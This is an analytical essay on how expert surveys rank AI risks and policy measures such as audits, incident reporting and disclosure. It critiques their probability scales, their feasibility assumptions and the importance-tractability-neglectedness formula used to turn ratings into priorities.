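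False information would fall from the top five to seventh at best if the risks were ranked by their chance of causing catastrophe. AI misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals or values, and governance failure, meaning regulation that doesn't keep pace with AI, would both rank above it, with chances of about 17 and 14 percent under business as usual. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described the published top five as standing out for their higher probabilities.

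The study's own website makes this mistake easier. MIT's interactive chart *Severity Rankings* sorts risks by the chance of catastrophe by default, and readers have to switch views to see mean severity. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* plots expected severity against the likelihood of significant harm. It resembles the grid of likelihood and impact that risk managers use, but expected severity already includes likelihood, so multiplying the two axes would count likelihood twice.

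The order changes again under pragmatic mitigations, meaning that companies and governments take sensible precautions. Five risks then stay above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12 percent each, and power centralisation at 11 percent, level with inequality and unemployment. Environmental harm, which only 34 people rated, and inequality are not in the original top five, while competitive dynamics drops from about 17 percent to 7 percent. A government that expects reasonable regulation would therefore worry more about data centres' energy use and lost jobs, and less about a race between developers, than one that expects weak regulation.

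The order changes again when experts are asked which risks worry them most. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI systems and misplaced trust in their advice, came eighth when the whole panel named its top concerns, but 20th by severity, which only specialists in each risk had rated. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside experts' own fields may have been more salient to them, or that the severity scale misses some of what they care about.

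The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance. One panellist described a gradual, unnoticed loss of critical judgement that becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. That worry is hard to express as a number of deaths or dollars by 2030. Power centralisation ranks high on both lists, and 23.5 percent of experts named it as a top concern, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. Funders who want a priority that doesn't depend much on the criterion used have a better case for these two risks than for false information or competitive dynamics.

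### Why the drop does not measure tractability

A funder could use the difference between the two scenarios to rank risks by tractability only if that difference showed how much good mitigation does. The chance of catastrophe falls by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment.

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for the large drops but say their study can't distinguish between them. Experts may believe that precautions work especially well against these risks, or they may have had in mind measures that are already under way. The drops may also be large because a probability that starts high has more room to fall.

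Dividing each drop by its starting point gives a rough check on the third explanation. The chance of catastrophe falls by 39 percent of its original value for power centralisation, 43 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 44 percent for dangerous capabilities and about 47 percent for misalignment. These four proportions are similar, so much of the variation in percentage points could come from the different starting points. Competitive dynamics has a larger proportional fall, at 58 percent.

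Some experts may think that a race between developers is easy to slow. One argued that companies could form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police one another and set minimum standards. The same expert was less certain about rivalry between countries. But the drop may also come from how the scenario was defined. If companies and governments are all making sensible efforts to reduce risk, the race has already eased somewhat. The drop would then show that a world with less racing is safer, which doesn't help a funder who wants to know how to slow the race.

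Mean severity fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Precautions may help about equally against risks as different as privacy breaches and bioweapons, or many experts may have taken a standard amount off each estimate. One panellist wondered how much cognitive bias contributed to shifts of a round number such as 5 or 10 percent.

The scenario also includes no budget or specific measure, which a tractability estimate needs. Saeri and colleagues kept the description to one sentence because they feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result, and they say that the study does not address tractability.

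A risk that stays high with mitigations could therefore warrant more or less money. If environmental harm remains at 12 percent because cheap measures don't work, spending more on them would be a waste. Saeri and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate may call for a different approach, such as restricting deployment, placing a moratorium on frontier development, or helping society adapt. They propose a separate Delphi study to rate possible measures.

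### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Experts also rated seven groups, from AI developers to the general public, on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and "affected stakeholders", people who live with the effects of AI decisions without necessarily using the systems, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders had a median responsibility rating of only 2 or 3 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The developers' median vulnerability ratings were typically 3 or 4.

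MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's results page, calls this a "responsibility gap". The gap alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Airline passengers are most exposed to a faulty aircraft, but nobody expects them to inspect it. Saeri and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries manage this gap with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. They argue that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing, so the people at risk have little recourse and developers face little pressure to protect them.

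From this they recommend intervening upstream. The same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into it can reduce several risks at once, while action by users may come too late. They also recommend not relying on developers to act voluntarily, because a company that slows down to make its model safer pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to others. Saeri and colleagues therefore favour measures such as regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Slattery adds that laws and treaties may become necessary.

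The case for regulation is reasonable, but it comes mainly from economic theory about harms to third parties. The panel did not rate liability, insurance and voluntary standards against one another. The responsibility score also combines who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and who contributes to the harm. A policymaker choosing where to intervene most needs to know who has the skills and resources, and a single score can't isolate that. A court deciding who should pay would care more about who contributes to the harm.

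One panellist rated governance bodies as only minimally responsible for fraud and compared them to judges, who hold criminals to account but aren't responsible for the crimes. Another argued that the companies that adopt chatbots are responsible for the workers displaced, and that chatbot makers are no more responsible than makers of solar cells are for coal miners who lose their jobs. A third thought businesses deploying AI were primarily responsible for privacy because they choose which data to collect, how long to keep it and which suppliers to use.

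The best place to intervene depends on the risk. Securing model weights against theft is a job for developers, while rules on how long to keep customers' data mainly concern the businesses that deploy AI. For inequality and the concentration of power, Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy and labour protections, which a developer's safety team is not responsible for.

The panel also rated 14 sectors of the economy and found information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. It rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. These ratings could help a government decide where to strengthen defences while it works on rules for developers.

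TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* argues that policymakers respond first to risks that fit existing security institutions. Its main example is a US executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, which followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panellist and co-founder of an AI governance company, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model may still be the wrong tool for choosing whom to hire. His company would benefit from wider governance rules, but the panel's results support his broader point that securing models is not enough, since the panel ranked power centralisation close to weapons and cyberattacks.

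### How much weight the probabilities can bear

The headline figures are easy to misread because the catastrophic level covers such different outcomes. Axios described the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions, but the panel's 21.5 percent also includes a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. That financial threshold is very low relative to deaths. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, while rich countries typically value a life at millions of dollars when they assess safety rules.

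The $100 billion threshold for catastrophic harm is low. Over five years, it averages $20 billion a year, and one panellist thought that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the harm would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

A few experts who reasoned this way could have raised the averages a lot. About 84 people rated weapons and cyberattacks. If 74 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and the other ten considered it certain because losses had already passed the threshold, the average would be 20.7 percent, almost the same as the published 21.0 percent. The real answers may be distributed differently, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

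Saeri and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say that the descriptions of a given level may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. But they argue that comparing such different harms requires some scale, that they used the best one they could find, and that developing a better one would take a separate Delphi study.

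Forecasters have given much lower probabilities than the panel, but for more extreme events. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The panel gave every risk at least 5 percent with mitigations in place, about 14 times the top of that range. Saeri and colleagues note that the definitions differ, since one tournament required 800 million deaths rather than one million.

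The stricter threshold must explain part of the difference, but the choice of people probably explains some too. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger to estimate the chance of the same outcome, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group, all of them experts in the subject, gave it a 20 percent chance. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The gap is wider than usual because the organisers chose people who disagreed, but it shows that a shared definition and long discussion don't guarantee similar estimates.

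Saeri and colleagues concede that their panel may be less well calibrated than forecasters, so events it gives a 10 percent chance may not happen 10 percent of the time. They also say its estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This is weak reassurance, because estimates of 2 percent and 20 percent would count as consistent. The forecasting question they cite also differs from theirs, since it is about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

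Vasco Grilo raised another objection in the comments on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because people are building it into everything. For example, criminals who commit fraud with AI might otherwise have done it by telephone.

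The study has no estimate of the same harms without AI, so it can't be used to settle Grilo's point. At least one panellist had the same difficulty while filling in the survey, and described a formula for estimating kidney function that performs worse for some groups of patients, some of whom miss out on transplants and die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Counting every death linked to the formula would then exaggerate the harm it adds. The added harm is more useful for setting priorities, because removing AI from a problem that would exist anyway achieves little.

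Combining the probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe would be misleading, because the categories overlap and a single disaster could count under several of them. The press release from MIT Sloan warns against this for the same reason. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. But because the categories overlap, the actual figures, treated as one set of beliefs, are consistent with an overall chance anywhere from 21.5 percent, if every catastrophe involved dangerous capabilities, to near certainty.

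Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks, including guidelines for dams, would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT group behind the study, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Yet the paper also describes its probabilities as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10 percent line. The probabilities also mix deaths and financial losses, which makes it hard to hold AI to the same limit as a dam.

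In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery tells Burnham that the team is identifying what experts think is "worth paying attention to now", not predicting that these things will happen. The study supports this more modest claim even if its probabilities are much too high. If the panel overstated the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities tenfold, the real chance would be about 2 percent. A 2 percent chance of losing at least $100 billion is an expected loss of at least $2 billion, enough to justify substantial spending on any measure that would reliably reduce it.

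## Rating policy measures by how well they would work

A government may accept that AI-enabled cyberattacks are a grave risk but not know whether to require audits, pay for security research or license large models. The mitigation scenario in the study by Saeri and colleagues doesn't help with that choice because it combined all practical precautions and named none of them. Other researchers have rated measures individually, but their results differ a good deal, partly because they asked different questions. For example, an expert may think audits are a good idea but doubt that they would prevent many disasters and expect no parliament to require them.

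### Two early surveys

In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sent a list of 50 practices to 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society. They asked how far each person agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should adopt each practice, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Fifty-one people replied, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

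On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each practice, and only 4.5 percent of the 2,285 ratings indicated disagreement. Seven practices, including third-party audits of models, risk assessments before release, and red teaming, each had 98 percent agreement, or all but one of the 51 respondents. The least popular practice, notifying rival companies before releasing a powerful model, still averaged 0.4, which is above neutral.

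A legislator can't use such a tie to decide which practice to require first, and the statements gave no costs or deadlines that might have separated the practices. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised the scores, but they call the result "a feature, not a bug" because standard-setters can start from practices that already have broad support. That is a fair defence of a survey meant to find common ground, but it is weaker support for their suggestion that regulators use the findings to prioritise interventions. They also didn't ask for reasons, so they can only guess whether respondents thought notifying rivals was undesirable or merely impractical.

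Company staff supported the measures most, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. Support didn't reliably lead to adoption. Respondents favored a chief risk officer and a board risk committee (1.4 each) and an internal audit team (1.3), but the leading companies appeared to have none of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers, a wider group than the companies whose staff responded in 2023, on how they govern risk. Eight scored zero for executive risk officers and seven for internal auditing. The median score for risk governance as a whole was 20 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 49 percent.

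Rethink Priorities asked about funding instead in its 2022 survey on 53 intermediate goals. This question is closer to a funder's decision, because a respondent can approve of a goal and still think that more money would do little for it. It also asked respondents for their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage transformative AI. These could help explain their other answers, since a goal such as stricter export controls may look valuable under one plan and harmful under another.

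Readers who request the results must also agree to rules about sharing them, which makes it hard to use the answers in public debate or compare them with later rankings. The answers soon became dated. A member of the Rethink Priorities team noted on the forum LessWrong that the survey predated ChatGPT, which had opened up new chances to influence policy, and that the report might therefore seem to have odd omissions. Two training programmes still put the report on their reading lists as an overview of the field.

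### Would the measure reduce the risk?

In a survey published in November 2024, while the EU was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI, 76 experts judged whether each of 27 measures from the literature would reduce four systemic risks. Systemic risks are large-scale risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models, and the survey covered disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. The experts were told to assume that the law required each measure and that regulators enforced it well.

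Experts most often agreed that three measures would be effective. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed on reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, 70 to 86 percent on risk assessments before release, and 62 to 87 percent on third-party audits before release. These ranges overlap so much that the order among the three means little. Even if all 76 experts had rated a measure, a result of 80 percent would have a sampling margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

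All three measures had majority support for every risk, from discrimination to weapons. People who disagree about which risk comes first could therefore back the same measures, and a government might not have to settle the ranking of risks before acting. But the same measure can require different work for different risks. An auditor who checks whether a model treats job applicants fairly needs different tests, data and colleagues from one who checks whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. A law that only required "audits" would leave open which of these checks the auditor had to do, and people would have to argue about priorities again when writing the standard.

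Surveys that rank measures by how many experts agree they would work also ignore how well each would work, so they favour measures that seem certain to help a little over measures that might help a lot. Suppose ten experts all think measure A would cut a risk by 2 percent, while seven of them think measure B would halve it and three think B would do nothing. Measure A ranks higher because 100 percent of the experts think it would work, compared with 70 percent for B, even though the average expected reduction is 2 percent for A and 35 percent for B.

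Incident reporting may have benefited from this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that reporting limits further harm, exposes weaknesses in existing controls and guides repairs, but doesn't prevent hazards beforehand. Guiding repairs also requires clearer links between reports and concrete responses than current practice provides. Reporting suits harms that recur, such as fraud or biased decisions, because early victims' complaints can help later ones. For a disaster that happens once, it helps only if there are near misses to learn from and someone acts on them. The high rating in the 2024 survey covers more than incident reports, because the measure also included security information sharing, which can stop an attack on a second company after the first has described it.

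### Feasible in what sense?

The same experts also judged technical feasibility, and at least 91 percent of them called each of the 27 measures feasible. Feasibility therefore can't do much to separate the measures. If a planner multiplied effectiveness by feasibility, any measure's score would fall by at most 9 percent, which is no more than the sampling margin on its effectiveness rating.

The near-unanimity is unsurprising, because the question was whether the measures were technically feasible. Companies know how to fill in an incident report or let an outside team test a model. The obstacles are more often a shortage of qualified auditors, fear of lawsuits, trade secrets, or a legislature that won't pass the bill, and an expert could expect all of these and still call the measure technically feasible.

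Assuming that each measure is a well-enforced law removes most of the remaining obstacles. The assumption makes the ratings comparable, because otherwise one expert might picture a voluntary pledge and another a criminal statute. But the ratings then describe each measure at its best. They don't show whether a voluntary version would achieve half as much or nothing, and a government needs to know that to choose between a law and a pledge. The assumption also favours measures that are hard to enforce. An audit regime that would work well with 200 skilled inspectors gets full credit even in a country that has only five inspectors.

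*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists on EU policy in mid-2024. Of six factors that might keep European AI regulation effective as the technology changes, enough resources for enforcement came first, with 84 percent calling it important. It scored well ahead of the Act's risk-based approach and its technology-neutral definition of AI. Experts in the other survey had been told to assume that enforcement would have enough resources.

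### The same measure under other questions

RAND researchers dropped the assumption and got very different results in a Delphi study reported in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). In the study, 24 US experts judged the feasibility and desirability of 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what lowest, and voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest, though they had limited enthusiasm even for these.

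Audits show how much the question matters:

| Study | What experts judged | How audits fared |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Whether AI companies should commission them | 98 percent agreed |
| Systemic-risk survey, 2024 | Whether they would reduce four risks under a well-enforced law | 62 to 87 percent agreed |
| Gekker and colleagues | Importance and cost-effectiveness among 68 security projects | Seventh and second |
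| Romanosky and colleagues | Feasibility and desirability of making them mandatory in the US | Among the least promising of 11 categories |

These results are compatible. Gekker and colleagues meant security audits, whereas the audits in the first two surveys were tests of models. An expert could also consistently believe that companies should have audits, that audits would help if a competent regulator backed them, that they are good value, and that Congress won't require them.

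Timing may explain part of the American pessimism. Romanosky and colleagues ran their three rounds in January and February 2025, as a new US administration took office. Participants became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for five to ten years. The repeated rounds may also have contributed, because reading one another's objections gives people more reasons for doubt than spending 15 seconds on a statement.

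Disclosure does well under both kinds of question. Incident reporting and information sharing ranked highest in the systemic-risk survey, and incentives to find and disclose risks were among the two most promising categories for the RAND panel. The case for disclosure is stronger than the case for audits for someone who wants a measure that doesn't depend on legislative support. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal protection (safe harbours) for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems as near-term steps.

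The European panel took the opposite view of voluntary measures. Eighty percent disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Only two people from industry took part in Ojanen and colleagues' first round and one in the second, which may have made the opposition stronger. The panels also judged different things. The Americans considered feasibility as well as desirability under a federal government they expected to do little, while the Europeans already had a law and were asked what should support it.

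Ojanen and colleagues asked experts about desirability and probability separately. Strong global instruments for governing AI by the end of the decade were considered desirable by 86 percent of the experts, but only about 28 percent thought they were likely. There was a similar gap for new channels for citizens to take part in AI governance. Respondents also ranked citizen participation last among the priorities, although several praised it in their comments. Some complained that the ranking questions were difficult because many options seemed equally important, and the team dropped such questions from the second round.

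How a policy's low chance of adoption should affect its priority depends on who is choosing. A small foundation can do little to change the views of the US Congress, so it mostly has to plan around them. A legislator who rejects mandatory audits because experts expect legislators to reject them is reasoning in a circle, since the legislator's own vote is part of what the experts were predicting. A large funder of advocacy would want to know how much a given campaign could raise the chance of adoption, which neither panel estimated.

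### Measures in combination

Governments rarely adopt one measure alone, and adding up the ratings of single measures doesn't show how well they would work together. Suppose two safeguards would each stop half of all attacks. Together they would stop 75 percent if they fail independently, but only 50 percent if they catch the same attacks. The ten highest-rated measures on a list may therefore be a poor combination, particularly if several are versions of the same pre-release check.

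The systemic-risk survey addressed this with a separate question asking experts for the best combination of ten measures. Experts again chose the three leading measures most often. More than 40 percent chose each one, but if every expert had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37 percent of the combinations. The question was meant to find out which measures experts would combine, but counting how often each one appears doesn't show this. If half the experts chose one measure and the other half chose another as a substitute, the counts would be the same as if half had chosen both. There are about 8.4 million possible sets of ten, far too many for a panel to compare.

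Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used software to search through the combinations. They worked on three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed the measures, 31 of them for political manipulation, which can combine in more than 2 billion ways. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best sets found so far, looked for sets with a high value of

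$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

Here M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is public support, and α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. For M, a language model rewrote short stories about the harm as though the chosen measures were in force. A model adjusted to match ratings by members of the public then scored how severe the harm was in the rewritten stories and how many people it affected. Because the language model rewrote each story with all the chosen measures in force at once, the method can in principle account for measures that reinforce or duplicate each other.

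The research team rated costs themselves, from 1 for something an organisation could manage within its budget to 3 for a major new expense, with 4 for measures that were legally or technically impossible. A measure got a 4 if even one panellist judged it impossible. Legal action against news organisations that spread fake news was rated 4, although the public gave it moderate support. This test is much harsher than the one all 27 measures passed in the 2024 survey, and it separates the measures better, but it depends on a small panel whose members agreed only moderately.

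The measures the algorithm selected depended on how the user weighted the criteria. With equal weights, it selected only a few cheap and popular measures, while a heavier weight on reducing harm produced long and varied lists. For example, asking news publishers to disclose their use of AI had a cost of 1 and a public support score of 19.74, while teaching digital literacy in schools had a cost of 3 and a support score of 18.04. Disclosure is cheaper and more popular, so the schools programme can rank higher only if it does more to reduce harm and the user gives harm reduction enough weight.

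Barnett and colleagues say that their harm scores reflect perceived rather than actual reductions in harm. The method measures how much less alarming a story becomes when a language model writes the policy into it. If the model tends to write that labels make readers more careful, labels will score well whether or not real readers notice them. The team offers the highest-scoring sets of policies as a starting point for deliberation, which is a reasonable use because the search can find combinations that a committee would not have thought to discuss.

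### From agreement to measured effects

Expert opinion is more useful when it includes numerical forecasts that can later be checked against events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. With that AI capability, the estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

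Together, the two safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the increase. In that scenario, cutting the chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths in the year. A government can compare that figure with the cost of screening, which it couldn't do with a statement that 80 percent of experts consider screening effective. However, the figure covers both safeguards combined, so a government can't use it to decide which one to fund first.

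The estimates are still opinions, and some forecasts by the same experts have already proved wrong. Most participants predicted that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. Misjudging how soon the danger would arrive doesn't prove that the experts also misjudged the safeguards, but it is a reason to check their estimates.

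A randomised trial by the research group Active Site allowed a more direct test of expert judgement. The trial measured how access to language models affected people's skills in a biology laboratory, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology to predict the results. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), the superforecasters' predictions were closer. This gives some reason to doubt studies of effectiveness that rely on specialists alone, though one trial of a single question can't show that generalists would also be better judges of audits or incident reporting.

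After participants saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates of the risk of an outbreak narrowed noticeably, and most estimates fell slightly. The concerned and sceptical forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together had hardly changed their estimates after arguing at length. The trial results may have been more persuasive than discussion alone.

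However, the trial measured a danger rather than a safeguard. To measure what a policy achieves, researchers have to compare harm with and without it, for instance between countries that adopt a rule at different times, or between audited companies and similar unaudited ones. Such evidence is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the science, finds only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to assess it.

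The effectiveness rating for incident reporting leaves out its value as a source of data. Besides reducing some harms itself, reporting would supply the counts needed to find out whether audits, risk assessments and other measures reduce them too. When reporting becomes compulsory, recorded incidents will rise even if real harm stays the same, so a government that introduced reporting and audits together could mistake the increase for a sign that the audits had failed. If it introduced reporting first and waited for the figures to stabilise, it would have a baseline for judging later requirements.

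## Turning ratings into a ranking

To turn expert ratings into a ranking, someone has to combine them with a formula. If one measure is rated high on importance and low on tractability, and another is rated the reverse, the formula determines which ranks higher. Effective altruists, who try to work out which uses of time and money do the most good, multiply three factors. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied two, and Gekker and colleagues divided one factor by the product of two others.

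### The three-factor formula

How much good one more dollar would do is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Written as fractions, the three factors multiply to good done per dollar because the middle terms cancel:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

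Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 10,000 lives, so each percent solved saves 100. The field spends $10 million a year, and a 10 percent increase would solve 0.5 percent of the problem, or 0.05 percent for each 1 percent increase. One dollar increases the budget by 0.00001 percent. Multiplying 100 by 0.05 by 0.00001 gives 0.00005 lives saved per dollar, or one life for every $20,000.

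The split is useful because the three factors need different evidence. A donor can often look up how much harm a problem does and how much others spend on it. Tractability requires a forecast, and 80,000 Hours says it is usually the hardest of the three to score.

A little calculus shows what the formula assumes. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem and p(R) the share of it that total spending R solves. The next dollar is then worth V times the slope of p, and multiplying and dividing by R gives the three factors again:

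$$V\,p'(R) = V \times R\,p'(R) \times \frac{1}{R}$$

The last term, 1/R, is neglectedness, and it is a good guide to where money should go only if the middle term, tractability, is about the same in large and small fields. That happens when every doubling of spending solves the same additional share of the problem. In that case p(R) is k ln R plus a constant, so R p′(R) equals k at any level of spending. Cotton-Barratt calls this pattern the "law of logarithmic returns" and proposes it for fields that contain many different problems, over a reasonable range of spending.

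Other curves give neglect less weight. If progress grew with the square root of spending, an extra dollar in a $10 million field would do ten times as much good as in an equally important $1 billion field, compared with a hundred times as much under logarithmic returns. A funder who knows only the two budgets can't tell which curve is right.

To apply the formula, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. A problem that attracts $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that attracts $1 billion scores 4. The organisation then adds the three scores, because adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the original numbers. It needs a logarithmic scale because the factors vary so much. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming,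 a difference of more than a thousandfold in neglectedness alone.

### Objections to the formula

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, treats the cancelling as a flaw. It argues that if the middle quantities drop out, their real values don't affect how much good a dollar does, and one might as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. The algebra is correct, but a donor can look up a field's budget and use it to estimate a quantity that nobody can observe. The objection does show that the formula is only a means of estimation, so a donor who can directly estimate what a particular project would achieve doesn't need it.

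The essay also points out that the formula breaks down when nobody is working on a problem, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to every problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

All-or-nothing problems cause more trouble. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of vaccines, where nearly all the benefit arrives when the work is finished. Tamper-proof hardware for model weights may be similar. If a design needs $50 million of development before it protects anything, the first $10 million achieves nothing by itself, however neglected the field is. A formula that assumes diminishing returns would rate that first $10 million as the best buy.

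The score also depends on how broadly the rater defines the problem. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a LessWrong post about back-of-the-envelope calculations with the three factors, warns against using a broad definition for importance and a narrow one for neglectedness. For example, a rater might count all the harm that AI could do but only the budgets of organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. This leaves out standards bodies, much academic work and security teams at AI companies, so the problem looks more neglected than it is.

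Widening the definition can raise the score even when the rater uses it consistently. In the post's example, a programme to vaccinate 100 people is expanded to include another 100,000 hard-to-reach people in a war zone. Importance rises about a thousandfold. If the rater uses the common rule of thumb that tractability rarely differs by more than a factor of 100, the programme now scores at least ten times higher, although the next dollar still goes to the same 100 people. 80,000 Hours also warns about narrow definitions, because malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole. Malaria's higher score is justified because it is an unusually promising part of global health, but comparing it with a broadly defined problem would still be misleading.

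*ITN 201* recommends the formula mainly for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. For other problems, it warns of "conclusion-laundering", in which an author's opinion is restated as a number without new evidence. One suggested safeguard is to change the inputs and see whether the result holds. Few AI risks are as well defined as malaria, so this check is especially useful for AI rankings.

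### Multiplying importance by tractability

O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed with two statements about each research area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, the statement was that solving the area's main challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25, which they call "promise". These five areas came first:

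| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
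| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The first area concerns forecasting which new abilities will appear as developers train larger models. Three of the other four involve testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

The formula has no separate factor for neglectedness and may not need one. In the three-factor formula, tractability multiplied by neglectedness gives the share of the problem solved per extra dollar, which is roughly what respondents estimated when they rated the statement about $10 million. A careful respondent would already have allowed for existing funding, so a funder who divided the promise score by current spending would count neglectedness twice. But the statement didn't mention current spending, and it is unknown how many respondents considered it.

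O'Brien and colleagues describe the leading areas as neglected, with too little funding relative to the risk. Their evidence is thin. Only five of the 31 respondents who prioritised these areas wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck.

A change of one point in a single rating could change the order at the top. If one of the three people who rated the first area's importance had given it 4 instead of 5, its promise would be about 19.8, which would put it third. The second area's three tractability ratings average 4.33, and one more point among them would raise its promise to 21.8, which would put it first.

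Areas with more raters have more stable ranks. Nine people rated the oversight of AI agents on both criteria, and it would stay fourth if one of them lowered either score by a point. "Detecting and addressing previously unmeasured or latent capabilities", the search for harmful abilities that a model hides or that nobody has tested for, ranked sixth with 16 raters. It would fall one place if one of them lowered its importance score by a point. These two areas were also among the five on which respondents agreed most. A funder who wants an area that would probably rank highly again in a second survey has better grounds for choosing either of them than the area that came first.

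O'Brien and colleagues' choice to multiply the averages makes little difference to the ranking. If they had added them instead, the same five areas would lead in the same order, except that the second and third would tie. The small number of raters is a much bigger weakness.

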